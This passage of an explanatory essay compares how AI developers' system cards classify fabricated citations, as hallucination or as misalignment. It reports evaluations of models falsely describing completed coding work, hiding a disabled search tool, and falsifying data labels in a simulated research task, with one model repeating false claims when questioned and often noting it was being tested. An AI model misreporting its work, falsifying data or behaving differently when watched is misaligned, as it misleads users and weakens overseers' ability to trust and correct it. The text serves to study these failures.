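Citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support gets the mildest verdicts, since the error is probably a failure of recall and the AI of 2022 could hardly have detected it. Those verdicts don't reflect the harm it does, because such a citation can mislead people for years.

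### How developers classify fabrication now

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers hallucinations and alignment in separate sections. The alignment section includes tests of whether a model deceives users. One checks whether the model's final report on a coding task contains false claims about completed actions, access to tools or verification. Another disables the search tool and checks whether the model discloses this. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the disabled search tool ten times as often.

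OpenAI is concerned about deception because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because the deception may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety.

If Astra invented a paper, the error would therefore count as a hallucination, but if it also falsely claimed to have looked the paper up, that would be deception. This distinction is sensible, because a model has a record of its own actions in the conversation but not of every paper in the world. It is less clear in OpenAI's review of coding work, which counts overstating confidence as misalignment, usually of low severity, because a fabricated citation with no sign of doubt overstates confidence almost by definition. The review's monitor also flags concealed uncertainty.

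In that review, the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. A monitor graded any misalignment from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra at level 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. Flags at level 3 or above were far rarer: 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. If confident fabrication belongs on this scale at all, it would usually be near the bottom, well below deleting a user's data without asking.

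OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the card, lists the seven most important points about the safety of the launch. They include better alignment but not hallucination. OpenAI apparently regards factual errors more as a matter of quality than of safety.

The card includes one case of fabrication with better evidence of misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for strategic deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels. At the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34 runs.

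If changing the prompt removes an error, the model must have been able to avoid it. The Codex definition requires this kind of evidence, and Galactica's critics lacked it. Astra also repeated some of its false claims when questioned afterwards. Apollo cautioned that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, in about half of the samples at the highest effort, so the low rate is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

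The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists assessments of honesty alongside agentic safety, and lists the alignment assessment separately. According to *Section 4a*, an independent summary, the card for Claude Mythos Preview includes honesty and hallucinations in the alignment assessment, together with destructive actions and cheating during training. The difference may reflect only how the chapters are arranged. Still, an invented fact counts as evidence about the model's alignment in the Mythos Preview card, while in OpenAI's card for Astra it mostly doesn't.

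Anthropic also has a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, and the Mythos Preview card assesses honesty as part of how well the model follows it. *Honesty & Hallucinations* requires Claude to assert only what it believes to be true and to avoid creating false impressions, for instance through framing. Claude should also express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low.

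The requirement not to guess covers models that have no belief about the answer, which tests for lying leave out. Under Anthropic's standard, a confident guess by such a model is a failure of honesty even if nobody can show an intention to deceive. Most of Galactica's fabricated citations would probably fail the standard for this reason.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its account of how its models should behave. In the alignment section of the Astra card, OpenAI describes training the model on many varied examples of how the Spec's principles apply in real situations. Readers comparing the two companies' alignment results should therefore check what each includes. A model that invents references but reports its own actions accurately could do well in OpenAI's alignment section and badly in Anthropic's.
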